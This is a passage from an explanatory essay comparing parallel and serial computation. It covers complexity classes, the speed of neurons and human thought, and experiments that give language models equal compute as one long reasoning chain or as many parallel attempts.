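Computer scientists use two classes of problem to study whether such shortcuts always exist. P contains the problems that a serial machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NC contains the problems that parallelism speeds up greatly. A parallel machine can solve them in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the *logarithm* of the size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size itself. The logarithm grows very slowly. For a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, and its square is about 400. NC includes adding a list of numbers, sorting a list, and multiplying matrices, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in neural networks.

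Every problem in NC is also in P, since a serial machine can simulate the processors one at a time. Nobody has proved whether every problem in P is also in NC. The problems in P that seem least likely to be in NC are called P-complete. Any problem in P can be translated into any P-complete problem by a fast parallel method, so if someone found a fast parallel method for solving one P-complete problem, every problem in P would have one.

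The standard example is finding the output of a circuit of simple logic gates from its inputs. The obvious method works through the circuit layer by layer, because each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it. If every gate's output goes to only one other gate, a rearrangement like Brent's makes the circuit shallow. But in most circuits, several gates use the same output. Giving each of them a separate source would mean copying the part of the circuit that produces that output. Shared parts within it would need copying too, so the number of copies can double with every layer. No known method avoids both the long wait and this growth in size.

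Parallel methods that apply to every computation gain far less. *Are Parallel Machines Always Faster Than Sequential Machines?* (Mak, 1993) discusses a result that reduces a running time of T steps to about T/log T. Ignoring fixed overheads, a million-step computation would run about 20 times faster, which would make up little of the difference for a machine whose units are each ten million times slower than its rival's.

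Most computer scientists expect that NC and P are different. If so, some useful problems will always take long chains of steps, and a machine with slow units will always handle large examples of them slowly. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis builds on this expectation. It is the conjecture that some AI tasks need longer chains of computation, and that more parallel computation can't substitute for them. If NC and P turned out to be the same, a machine with many slow units could in theory avoid the longest waits by using methods with shorter chains of steps. A machine with fewer, faster units still wouldn't fall behind, because it could use those methods too.

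The two classes are only a rough guide to actual machines. They describe how running time grows with problem size, and a problem of ordinary size may be manageable in either class. A method can qualify for NC but need an impractical number of processors. If that number is the cube of the problem's size, a million items would require 10^18 lanes, a million times as many as the many-lane machine has. A P-complete problem can have many easy cases, or allow a large parallel speed-up that doesn't meet the definition of NC.

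### What the model leaves out

Brent assumes that every processor can perform an arithmetic operation in one unit of time, and states that he ignores the time needed to access data, store results and communicate between processors. These are large omissions, because *Parallel computing* lists communication and synchronisation between subtasks among the greatest obstacles to good parallel performance. A real machine also takes time to assign operations to processors.

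The proof that the few-lane machine never loses depends heavily on free memory access, since it leaves out the time needed to move a trillion numbers to the machine's lanes and back in every tick. Suppose that, in the worked timings, fetching data makes the few-lane machine c times slower, while the many-lane machine never waits. On the task with a depth of 50, the few-lane machine's time rises from 0.1 seconds to 0.1 × c, and it is no longer faster once c reaches 5 or 6. With a depth of a million, it could be 100,000 times slower and still finish at the same time as the many-lane machine. On a task with a depth of 10 or less, the model gives the two machines nearly equal times, so even a small slowdown could make the few-lane machine the slower one.

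A robot with less parallelism might therefore do worse than a brain of equal throughput on broad, shallow tasks with a lot of data. Only measurements of real hardware can show how large c is.

### Boucher's argument from timing

The philosopher Andrew Boucher raises a more radical objection in *Parallel Machines* (1997), arguing that parallel computation differs fundamentally from sequential computation because it depends on time. He says parallel programs are non-deterministic and are not effective procedures, which are exact instructions that anyone could follow mechanically to a definite result. Since the brain works in parallel, he doubts that sequential computers can be made intelligent. If he is right, processing the units one at a time could fail however fast the serial machine is.

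Timing can change the result of a parallel computation. For example, two processors might share a stored number that starts at 1. One reads the number, adds 1 and writes back the result, while the other reads it, doubles it and writes back the result. If the adder finishes before the doubler starts, the final number is 4. In the opposite order it is 3. If both read the number before either writes, both write 2. The outcome depends on how quickly each processor runs, which the two programs don't determine.

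A serial computer can handle this by simulating the clocks. The program keeps a list of when each unit will next act, processes the earliest event, calculates when that unit will act again and returns to the list. If one unit acts every 3 milliseconds and another every 5, the program processes events at 3, 5, 6, 9 and 10 milliseconds of simulated time, in that order. It doesn't matter how long the computer takes over each event, unless the results are needed by a real-world deadline. The instructions and the delays together form an effective procedure, even if the instructions alone do not.

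The usual proof has a gap, though, which Copeland and Sylvan identify in *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*. The textbook method of interleaving, which performs a step of one machine and then a step of another, works only for machines that run in synchrony. A serial machine can also imitate unsynchronised machines if it can compute the delays between their steps, but some mathematically well-defined sequences of delays are impossible for any Turing machine to compute. Copeland and Sylvan imagine two machines that run forever and write binary digits on a shared tape, with a referee to settle ties. If one machine writes only zeros and the other only ones, the tape records the order in which they acted. With uncomputable delays, the two could produce an endless string of digits that no Turing machine can generate.

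This supports Boucher's claim that timing can matter, but gives little support to his conclusion about intelligence. The result requires the machines to run forever, whereas a person produces a finite amount of behaviour in a lifetime, and a serial machine could in principle print any finite stretch of digits from a stored list. Copeland and Sylvan reject that reply in general because somebody would have to work out the list first, and there may be no automatic way to do so. Their objection is a good one if a robot needs the particular digits that a particular set of uncomputable delays would produce. They think the brain could be a machine of this kind for all anyone knows, but their example gives no evidence that thinking uses such delays. The example also needs only two unsynchronised machines, and a computer with 100,000 lanes could have two clocks that drift apart, so it doesn't show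 that a robot would need as many parallel units as a brain.

If nobody knows the delays, a serial machine can still reproduce the range of possible outcomes. In the example of the shared number, it can perform the reads and writes in any permitted order and get 2, 3 or 4. To produce each result as often as the parallel machine does, it can draw each delay at random from the same distribution, using physical noise if pseudorandom numbers seem inadequate. It won't reproduce one particular run, but neither would a second copy of the parallel machine. A robot doesn't have to repeat the exact sequence of signals in a person's brain to be as intelligent as that person.

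Interleaving also answers a related argument about learning. In *Parallel Computation Is ESS*, Mondal and Ghosh (2013) describe a learner that collects programs and uses them to recognise inputs. A sequential learner tries one program after another, so if one runs forever on some input, the learner never reaches a later program that might have recognised it. The learner can't reliably avoid this, because no Turing machine can determine for every program whether it will stop. A parallel learner runs each program on its own machine, so one that never stops doesn't block the others. Mondal and Ghosh conclude that parallel learning would have an evolutionary advantage, but accept that parallel and sequential systems have the same computing power in principle.

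The sequential learner gets stuck only because it has to finish each program before it starts another. *How to simulate everything (all at once)* describes a single Turing machine that can simulate all Turing machines on all inputs because it doesn't wait for any of them to finish. A learner with one processor can likewise run one step of each program in turn. If the second of two programs would recognise the input in five steps, the learner recognises it by its tenth step, even if the first program runs forever. Mondal and Ghosh also show that their parallel learner is never slower than the sequential one, but they compare many machines with one machine of the same kind. A single machine that is N times faster can take turns running N programs in no more time than N parallel machines would need.

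The philosophy archive PhilArchive lists only two works that cite Boucher's paper, one of them a direct reply. Bringsjord (2001), in *In computation, parallel is nothing, physical everything*, maintains that parallelism is irrelevant and that Boucher had instead noticed that *physical* computation can differ fundamentally from the textbook kind, whether parallel or sequential. Bringsjord thinks human cognition may therefore be uncomputable. If so, a robot with an ordinary digital computer might not match human intelligence, and adding more parallel units wouldn't help.

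The computer scientist Selim Akl (2005) argues that no machine with a fixed number of operations per step can be truly universal, even with infinite memory and unlimited time, because some computations demand more operations in a step than the machine can perform. In *Unconventional Wisdom*, Akl (2018) also claims that some computations succeed in parallel but not in sequence, and that p processors can sometimes be more than p times as fast as one. These claims conflict with the imitation argument only if the task must be done before the imitation can finish.

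For a robot, such limits depend more on operations per second than on operations per step. Suppose a robot has a million touch sensors whose readings change 100 times a second. The few-lane machine can read only 100,000 sensors at once, but it can read all million in ten nanoseconds, long before any reading changes. If the readings changed every nanosecond, the few-lane machine would miss nine tenths of them. The many-lane machine has a lane for every sensor, but each lane acts only 100 times a second, so it would miss all but one reading in ten million.

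## How parallel and how sequential human thought is

A machine with fewer, faster processors gains most on long chains of dependent steps, and may lose on tasks that take few steps but involve a lot of data. People do both. They can recognise a dog at a glance, but long division takes them many steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. How well the robot would do therefore depends partly on how much human intelligence relies on each kind of processing.

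### The hundred-step argument

In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard estimated the maximum number of consecutive steps in fast thinking. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to react to its inputs and pass on a signal, and people do complicated things, such as recognising an object, in a few hundred milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds per step, half a second allows 100 consecutive steps. The brain can't run many thousands of consecutive steps in that time, so it must do a great deal at once.

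Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot measured one such response in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996). They showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if the picture contained an animal. Electrical signals from the brain differed between animal and non-animal pictures from about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. At 5 milliseconds per step, that is enough time for about 30 steps, including those inside the eye. By then the brain had begun to separate the two sets of pictures, but it may have done so using simple features that many animal photographs share, without yet having identified the animal.

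Movement can be almost as quick. The neurobiologist Liqun Luo writes in Nautilus that a tennis player can return a serve of up to 160 miles an hour within a few hundred milliseconds. The retina's circuits extract the ball's location, direction and speed after signals pass through only two or three connections. Luo puts the brain's limit at about 1,000 basic operations per second, because the fastest signals between neurons take about a millisecond. A 300-millisecond return would allow at most 300 steps, or 60 at the slower rate of 5 milliseconds each.

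Human visual processing is highly parallel. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) describe the primary visual cortex, the next major stage after the retina, as 10,000 modules that work in parallel. Each module has about 100,000 neurons and analyses one small patch of the image.

One step for a neuron can be several steps for a computer. Luo says that an average mammalian neuron receives about 1,000 inputs, and adding 1,000 numbers in pairs takes ten rounds. A hundred neural steps might therefore correspond to a chain of 1,000 additions, which the few-lane machine could finish in a millionth of a second. The robot can handle a chain that long, but the number of neurons working in parallel might be a problem, because the machine has to fetch data for about a billion of them in the primary visual cortex alone.

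### From half a second to an hour

The hundred-step limit depends on the deadline as well as the speed of neurons. At 200 steps per second, an hour of reasoning allows a chain of 720,000 steps, if the person can remember the intermediate results or write them down. A slow brain can therefore solve problems that need many sequential steps when it has time, but not when it has to act quickly, as in catching a falling cup.

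Each step of deliberate thought is much larger than a single neural signal. Zheng and Meister describe a memory champion who, while memorising a shuffled deck of cards, switches between mental operations every few tenths of a second. The champion recognises a card, stores it in short-term memory and adds it to an imagined story or walk to help recall the order. At three operations per second, a person would perform about 11,000 in an hour. Each operation lasts long enough for more than 60 neural steps and can involve a huge number of neurons at once. A long piece of reasoning is thus a sequence of computations that may each be as parallel as recognising a picture.

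If the brain needs its full throughput during each of those 11,000 operations, a robot with the same throughput also needs an hour. It can save a lot of time only if it finds a method that takes less work, or if much of the brain's activity contributes nothing to the task. The number of sequential operations therefore doesn't show that a serial computer could reason a million times faster than a person.

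### One decision at a time

Psychologists study the sequential side of thought by asking people to make two decisions in quick succession. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and presses one of two keys to indicate whether it was high or low. Shortly after the tone, a letter appears on a screen and the person names it. When the gap between the tone and the letter is short, the person names the letter later than they would have without the tone, often by a few tenths of a second. This delay, known as the psychological refractory period, disappears when the gap is long.

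A common explanation divides each task into perceiving, choosing and moving, and assumes that people can make only one choice at a time. Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 150 and moving 100, so that either task alone takes 350. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds after the tone but is still choosing a key until 250. The choice about the letter has to wait 100 milliseconds, so the response to it takes 450 milliseconds instead of 350. If the gap is 150 milliseconds or more, there is no wait. These times are illustrative, but experiments often find the same pattern, in which shortening the gap lengthens the second response time by nearly the same amount.

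Zheng and Meister cite this delay as evidence that central processing "appears to be strictly serial". They also point out that chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a powerful advantage. "Strictly" is probably too strong for human behaviour as a whole, since people walk and talk at the same time, and practice lets them drive or play an instrument with much less attention. Bozşahin (2024), in *Mobile Sequencers*, describes planning, language and other high-level processes as massively serial, even though the underlying neurons allow massive parallelism.

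### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister also estimate how much information human behaviour conveys. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A skilled typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and type random characters much more slowly.

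They calculate similar rates for other activities:

| Activity | Calculation or measurement | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters per second, at 1 bit each | 28 to 45 |
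| Speaking | Recordings in 17 languages | 39 |

The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. The competitor inspects the cube before starting to solve it, so the low rate during the inspection suggests that slow fingers aren't the main reason for the typist's low rate.

The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. Each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister therefore put the ratio between sensory input and behaviour at about 100 million to one. The rates they collect for behaviour range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, but that makes little difference to such a large ratio.

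The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that they leave out most of what the nervous system does. According to The New York Times (2024), he said that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he was convinced that very little information flows through the brain in conscious tasks. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski later argued that controlling movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. This objection is especially relevant to a robot, which has to keep its balance as well as think.

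Another objection is that people may learn a great deal from what they see without being aware of it. In response, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised. Even perfect adaptation would have meant learning only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. A large change in the brain can therefore reflect very little information, but the calculation doesn't measure everything a kitten learns without noticing. Zheng and Meister accept that faster unconscious learning is conceptually possible, though they know of no convincing proposal for how it would work.

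The estimate also depends on what counts as a different action. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the outcome of the task, while pressing the same key a millisecond later doesn't. The paper adds that all existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and fixed interfaces, which leaves some doubt about how fast people could work through a different connection.

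None of these figures measures computation. A mathematician who spends an hour checking a proof and then says "yes" has produced one bit, however much work the brain did to reach it. Ten bits per second therefore can't be compared with estimates like 10^14 operations per second, and it doesn't mean a tiny computer would be enough. It does show that the results of deliberate thought come out at a low bit rate, so a robot would need little bandwidth to deliver its decisions at a human pace.

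### Why people take turns

A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain why people handle demanding tasks one at a time. Zheng and Meister cite a realistic model of simple decision-making that needs only 2,000 neurons. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains.

Zheng and Meister suggest that the limit may be inherited from early animals, whose nervous systems guided them towards food. An animal can only be in one place and take one path at a time, so early animals had no use for a brain that followed several paths at once. If abstract thinking developed from the same machinery, it may have kept the restriction. Zheng and Meister admit that this doesn't explain how the brain's wiring imposes the limit.

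Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, offer an explanation based on wiring. They distinguish *interactive parallelism*, in which many units work together on the same input, from *independent parallelism*, in which separate groups of units do separate tasks. A network learns faster and applies its knowledge more widely if several tasks share internal representations, but those tasks can interfere with each other when the network performs them at the same time.

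The Stroop test shows this kind of interference in people. When the word "red" is printed in green ink, reading the word and naming the ink both produce a colour name, so the two responses compete. Xie and Alanwar report that in the original experiment, people took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 such words, compared with 63.3 seconds for plain coloured squares. The ink colours didn't slow them down when they only had to read the words.

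Petri and colleagues represent a task as a link from a kind of input to a kind of response. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or a response. They can also conflict through a third task that links the input of one to the response of the other, because preparing for both may trigger the third by accident. The largest set of tasks with no conflicts should be the most a network can do at once. To check this, the researchers trained 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks each. The predicted maximum almost perfectly matched the largest number of tasks each network could perform together with 90% accuracy.

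They then calculated that the maximum number of simultaneous tasks rises in proportion to the size of the network, but a network can reach that maximum only if the tasks are chosen so that they don't conflict. When circumstances determine the tasks, the average number a network can perform together rises much more slowly. This could explain why a brain with billions of neurons still has trouble doing two pieces of mental arithmetic at once.

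The trained networks are better evidence for the effect of sharing representations than for how much the brain shares them, because the researchers fixed some of the connections so that tasks with the same input would have similar representations. Their mathematical model treats interference as all or nothing, though they acknowledge that real interference comes in degrees.

If they are right, making a robot's hardware more parallel won't remove the limit as long as its tasks share representations. The robot could keep separate copies of its network for different tasks, but this would take more memory and more operations. It could also keep a single copy and finish one task quickly enough to start the next before anyone noticed a delay. A robot with less parallel hardware than a brain could therefore appear to do more things at once than a person, if each task needs only a small part of its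 throughput.

### What slow neurons explain

Luo's article supports the inference that human intelligence works because of parallelism. Neurons are slow and imprecise, yet a tennis player can return a serve. Luo attributes this to the huge number of neurons working at once and to each one combining signals from many others. If a single neuron represents a quantity with an error of about 1 in 100, averaging 100 such neurons reduces the error to about 1 in 1,000.

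This is a strong argument that a brain made of neurons has to be parallel, but a weaker one that a computer must be. A computer doesn't need 100 noisy copies of a number to get an accurate value, because a single 32-bit number can distinguish over four billion values. A robot could therefore do without any parallelism that only reduces noise. But Zheng and Meister doubt that noise explains the large number of neurons, since single neurons can be very precise and there is little evidence that the brain keeps many identical copies. So most of the brain's parallel activity is probably neurons doing different work, which the robot would have to do in some form.

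The tennis example also provides little evidence about the abilities that most distinguish people from other animals. Xie and Alanwar report that about three quarters of the surface of a macaque's cortex serves the senses and movement, compared with about half in humans. That leaves a larger share of the human cortex for other functions, including slow, deliberate thought. But the neurons there also work in parallel, so the larger share doesn't show that a less parallel machine could do the same job more easily.

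Interactive parallelism is a better argument for Luo's side, because combining many clues at once seems important for learning and for understanding a scene. But this only requires a method that combines the clues. The theory of computation shows that a less parallel machine can process the units in turn and get the same result, and it can do so in time if it and its memory are fast enough.

The competing inference is that brains evolved to be parallel because neurons are slow, and that methods needing long, fast chains of steps were never available to evolution. The hundred-step argument supports the second claim. For example, a method of processing images in 1,000 consecutive steps would have been too slow for any animal to use, however few operations it needed. The longest chains are impractical for neurons even without a deadline, since a billion consecutive steps would take them about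 two months.

A method that has little time to finish can also need more memory. Finding the sine of an angle in two steps requires an enormous table of answers, whereas 200 steps are enough to calculate it with hardly any stored data. The brain's vast number of connections may partly substitute for steps it has no time to take. If so, a faster machine might do the same task with less parallelism and less memory than the brain.

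Evolution was constrained by size and energy as well as speed. Xie and Alanwar note that the size and energy use of nerve fibres rise with the square of the rate at which they transmit information, so sending signals slowly saves space and energy. A robot with an ample power supply doesn't have to make the same trade-off. Kaj Sotala's 2012 survey of the possible advantages of digital minds lists greater serial speed separately from greater parallel speed, which allows for a machine that is ahead of the brain in one and behind in the other.

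None of this proves that better methods that use long chains of steps exist for the tasks people are good at. Recognising an image may not benefit from 1,000 consecutive steps. It is more plausible that long chains would help with planning and reasoning, since people already use fast computers to help with both. A person has to read the computer's answers at a few dozen bits per second, whereas a robot could have a fast serial processor built into its brain and use it thousands of times during a single decision.

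The success of artificial neural networks is only weak evidence that wide, shallow methods are best even on fast hardware. Luo points out that research on the visual system of mammals inspired deep learning, the approach behind these networks. Engineers therefore didn't find the method independently of the brain, and they might have found a better one by starting from the strengths of a computer.

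## Experiments that give AI models equal computation in parallel or in sequence

Researchers can fix the total computation an AI model uses and vary how much of it runs in sequence. This is close to rearranging a brain to do the same work in longer chains, which nobody can do. A language model might, for example, use all its computation on one long chain of reasoning or divide it among six separate attempts at the same question. These experiments can show which tasks benefit from long chains of dependent steps, but they vary the procedure and not the hardware, so they cannot show how fast a robot's memory would have to be.

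Tasks on which long chains do better favour the few-lane machine, because it can run them far more quickly than the other example machine. If separate attempts do better, the arithmetic gives neither machine much of an advantage.

### Why language models write out their steps

Current language models use a kind of network called a transformer, which passes tokens (words or pieces of words) through a fixed series of layers. Each layer uses information from other tokens to update the numbers that represent each token, and the next layer starts from the results. A layer processes all the tokens at the same time, so a longer text increases the amount of computation done in parallel but not the number of layers used in sequence.

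*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers. During training, the whole text is available from the start, so the model can process 32,768 tokens together in 96 steps, one for each layer. When the model generates text, it must finish each token before starting the next, so the same 32,768 tokens take 3,145,728 steps. Each step is a short chain of additions and multiplications, perhaps 100 rounds long if the machine adds numbers in pairs.

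A model that has to answer immediately gets 96 steps, however hard the question is. If it writes out intermediate results first (a "chain of thought"), each extra token adds another 96 steps.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had already proved in 2023, as Liu and colleagues report, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. A circuit can solve these problems with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A 2024 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal implies that a chain of thought removes this limit. If the chain's length can grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, a transformer can carry out any method whose number of steps on a serial computer grows no faster than such a power.

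Liu and colleagues discuss a problem whose everyday version is tracking five cups while somebody rearranges them. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cups. Combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs takes five rounds for 20 rearrangements and ten rounds for 1,000. The number of layers needed therefore grows slowly with the length of the sequence, and computer scientists believe that no fixed number is enough for every length. Without the extra layers, the network would have to memorise answers for whole sequences, and there are about 4 × 10^41 possible sequences of 20 rearrangements. With a chain of thought, the model can write down where the cups are after each move.

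### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that AI needs more computation in sequence, not just more in parallel, to make progress on many important problems, including reasoning, making decisions and predicting how physical systems change. They call a problem inherently serial if it falls outside NC, the class of problems that have fast parallel methods, so their argument depends on the unproved assumption that NC and P are different. The paper contains new theorems and other researchers' data, but no new experiments.

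Liu and colleagues use colliding billiard balls as an example. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that balls bouncing off walls and each other can carry out any computation. A quick parallel method for predicting where the balls end up would therefore also solve every problem in P quickly in parallel. Liu and colleagues extend the argument to video. A model that keeps track of each ball's position and speed can predict the next frame with little computation. If it stops tracking a ball that is out of view, it has to work through all the collisions since the ball was last visible.

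A robot also has to predict how objects move, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their claims. The claims apply to the hardest cases of a problem, and a parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up in practice. It may also give an approximate answer that is good enough. To catch a falling cup, a robot needs a rough prediction for the next half second, not an exact one for a thousand collisions.

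Their argument about mathematics is weaker for problems of ordinary size. They conclude that school problems are probably inherently serial because some quantities must be calculated before others, just as some gates in a circuit must wait for earlier gates. But that result describes how the number of sequential steps grows as problems get larger. A school problem with ten dependent calculations needs only about ten sequential steps, which even a slow machine can handle.

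Running steps in sequence doesn't always add useful depth, either. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and cleans it up over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if the output has a fixed size and a single pass of the underlying network is limited to TC⁰, the model can't solve problems outside that class, however many cleaning steps it runs. In practice, image quality stops improving at about 300 steps. A robot with fast lanes would gain little from software of this kind.

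### One long chain against many short ones

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, designed a task that strongly favors sequential computation. The model receives a randomly ordered list of links between numbered points, a starting point and two possible destinations. Only one destination is connected to the start, so a random guess is right half the time. The route passes through several junctions, each with a short path forward, a long path forward and a dead end.

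The researchers trained small four-layer transformers on this task, with the same amount of training text for each method. One model learned to write only the shortest route. Another learned to write out a search, including its wrong turns. On graphs with five junctions, the searching model found a valid route every time and the shortest-route model never did. Four layers weren't enough to work out which path led onward, so the shortest-route model had to guess at each junction, and its training text had no examples of recovering from a mistake.

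A random walker would follow the shortest route through all five junctions about once in 768 tries. It would need around 1,770 separate attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and each further junction would multiply that number by four. When Mirtaheri and colleagues fixed the total number of tokens for the searching model, one long search always did better than several shorter ones.

Three much larger reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, partly because they used many of those tokens to describe their approach. With shorter chains, taking a vote across many attempts helped little. Once the chains were long enough, improving accuracy by adding attempts took less computation than doing so by lengthening the chains further.

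Training can also teach a model to use longer chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that had learned to write routes without the wrong turns and repeatedly retrained it on its own successful answers. After four rounds, its success rate on graphs with three junctions rose from 21% to 92%, and its chains became longer. It had switched to a method that took more steps but was simple enough for its four layers to carry out.

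But separate attempts are a weak form of parallelism, because none can use what another has found. Processors that share results can solve the connection task quickly by repeatedly joining neighbouring stretches of the path in pairs, which covers 1,000 links in about ten rounds. Neurons exchange signals constantly, and the lanes of the many-lane machine could too. The poor results of separate attempts therefore don't show that a brain-like machine would do badly at this task.

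A wide neural network is a fairer example, because all the units in one layer can send their results to the next layer. Liu and colleagues include data from Kevin Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to control simulated bodies. On the most complex of three tasks, controlling a humanoid, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units. The wider network had over 100 times as many connections between its layers, but in this case the extra width didn't make up for having half as many layers.

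### Answering in sequence and voting in parallel

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared the two approaches using five openly available models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the parallel version, a model answered each question three, six or nine times separately, and the program put the answers to a vote. In the sequential version, the model received its earlier reasoning each time, with an instruction to check and continue it. Each attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens, so six attempts had a budget of 24,576 tokens either way.

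The sequential version scored higher in 43 of the 45 comparisons, with one tie and one narrow loss. These are the scores with six attempts on two of the tests:

| Model | AIME 2025, sequential | AIME 2025, parallel | GPQA-Diamond, sequential | GPQA-Diamond, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0% | 53.3% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7% | 30.0% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
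| Qwen3-235B | 76.7% | 30.0% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3% | 43.3% | 74.8% | 73.7% |

The largest differences may come from the token limit on each attempt. If a competition problem takes 10,000 tokens to solve and the limit is lower, every parallel attempt stops before it finishes, and voting among unfinished attempts can't help. The sequential version can continue from where it stopped. This would be an advantage of sequential computation, but it doesn't mean that checking an answer five more times is better than making five fresh attempts that all have enough tokens to finish.

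The exact scores may also be unreliable. An AIME edition has only 30 problems, so one problem changes a score by 3.3 percentage points. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. For GPT-OSS-120B with six attempts on AIME 2024, the main table lists 66.7% for the sequential version and 56.7% for the parallel one, but another table compares seven ways of combining the sequential answers, and none of them scores above 56.7%.

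In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck found further support for the general result in mathematics. They trained models to reason for a chosen length, and voting among short chains was almost always worse than one longer chain with the same total number of tokens. On tasks that require many steps of careful execution, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a Gemma3 model with 12 billion parameters improved only slightly by voting among direct answers, and much more by spending the same number of tokens on a chain of thought.

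One long chain of tokens takes more computation than several short chains with the same total length, because a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones in its chain. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the chain's length. One chain of 24,576 tokens needs about 300 million comparisons in each layer, while six separate chains of 4,096 need about 50 million in total. These comparisons are only part of a model's work, but they add substantially to the computation in very long chains. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that with answers of about 100,000 tokens, a single training step took around four hours on 256 graphics processors. The researchers therefore divided further reasoning among parallel threads.

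The two example machines would experience the choice very differently. Suppose a model has 96 layers and uses 10^11 operations per token. The budget of 24,576 tokens then takes about 2.5 × 10^15 operations, or 25 seconds of either machine's throughput. If each layer contains a chain of 100 operations, the times are:

| Procedure | Many-lane machine | Few-lane machine |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate chains of 4,096 tokens | about 4.6 days | about 25 seconds |
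| One chain of 24,576 tokens | about 27 days | about 25 seconds |

The few-lane machine gets the benefit of the long chain, which adds almost no time if the machine's memory is fast enough. Even the short chains are impractical on the many-lane machine.

### When separate attempts do better

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that ten parallel attempts did better than one long attempt when each of the ten had a tenth of the tokens. The ten attempts counted as a success if any of them was correct, and an attempt could involve many rounds of work. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026.

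| Test | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |

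Ten attempts did better on average in every test, but the gain depended heavily on the budget. On HealthBench, ten attempts did better than one once the total reached about 23,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, one attempt was better until the total reached at least nine million tokens. A mathematics problem evidently needs a long chain of reasoning before starting again helps more than continuing. The FrontierMath sample contained only 12 problems, so its small difference at the full budget means little.

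The scoring method also helps the parallel attempts, because it counts any correct answer as a success and so assumes that someone or something can recognise it. A programmer can often run tests to find which of ten programs works, but medical advice, where the gain was largest, usually has no such test. A small trial by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that another language model can pick out good answers well enough to recover much of the difference on some tests.

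Long attempts also often left much of their budget unused, because the researchers stopped an attempt when the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. When the model received no feedback on its answers, more than 90% of attempts on HealthBench, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath ended this way. The comparison therefore partly measures whether a model can think of something new after it has settled on an answer, since a fresh attempt starts without seeing that answer.

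Newer models gained less from separate attempts on all five tests. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts than with one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. The benefit of computing in sequence therefore depends on how well a model uses a long chain of reasoning, which recent models do better than earlier ones.

This may explain why two similar experiments gave opposite results. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had two reasoning models, QwQ and R1-Distill-32B, revise their answers 40 times. Ten separate attempts using the same number of tokens were much more likely to include a correct answer. Sharma and Chopra also tested repeated revision, but found that it usually did better than separate attempts. Zeng and colleagues' models were trained in long reasoning and could complete a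 chain of reasoning before the first revision. Most of Sharma and Chopra's largest gains came from models without that training, which had only 4,096 tokens for a first attempt.

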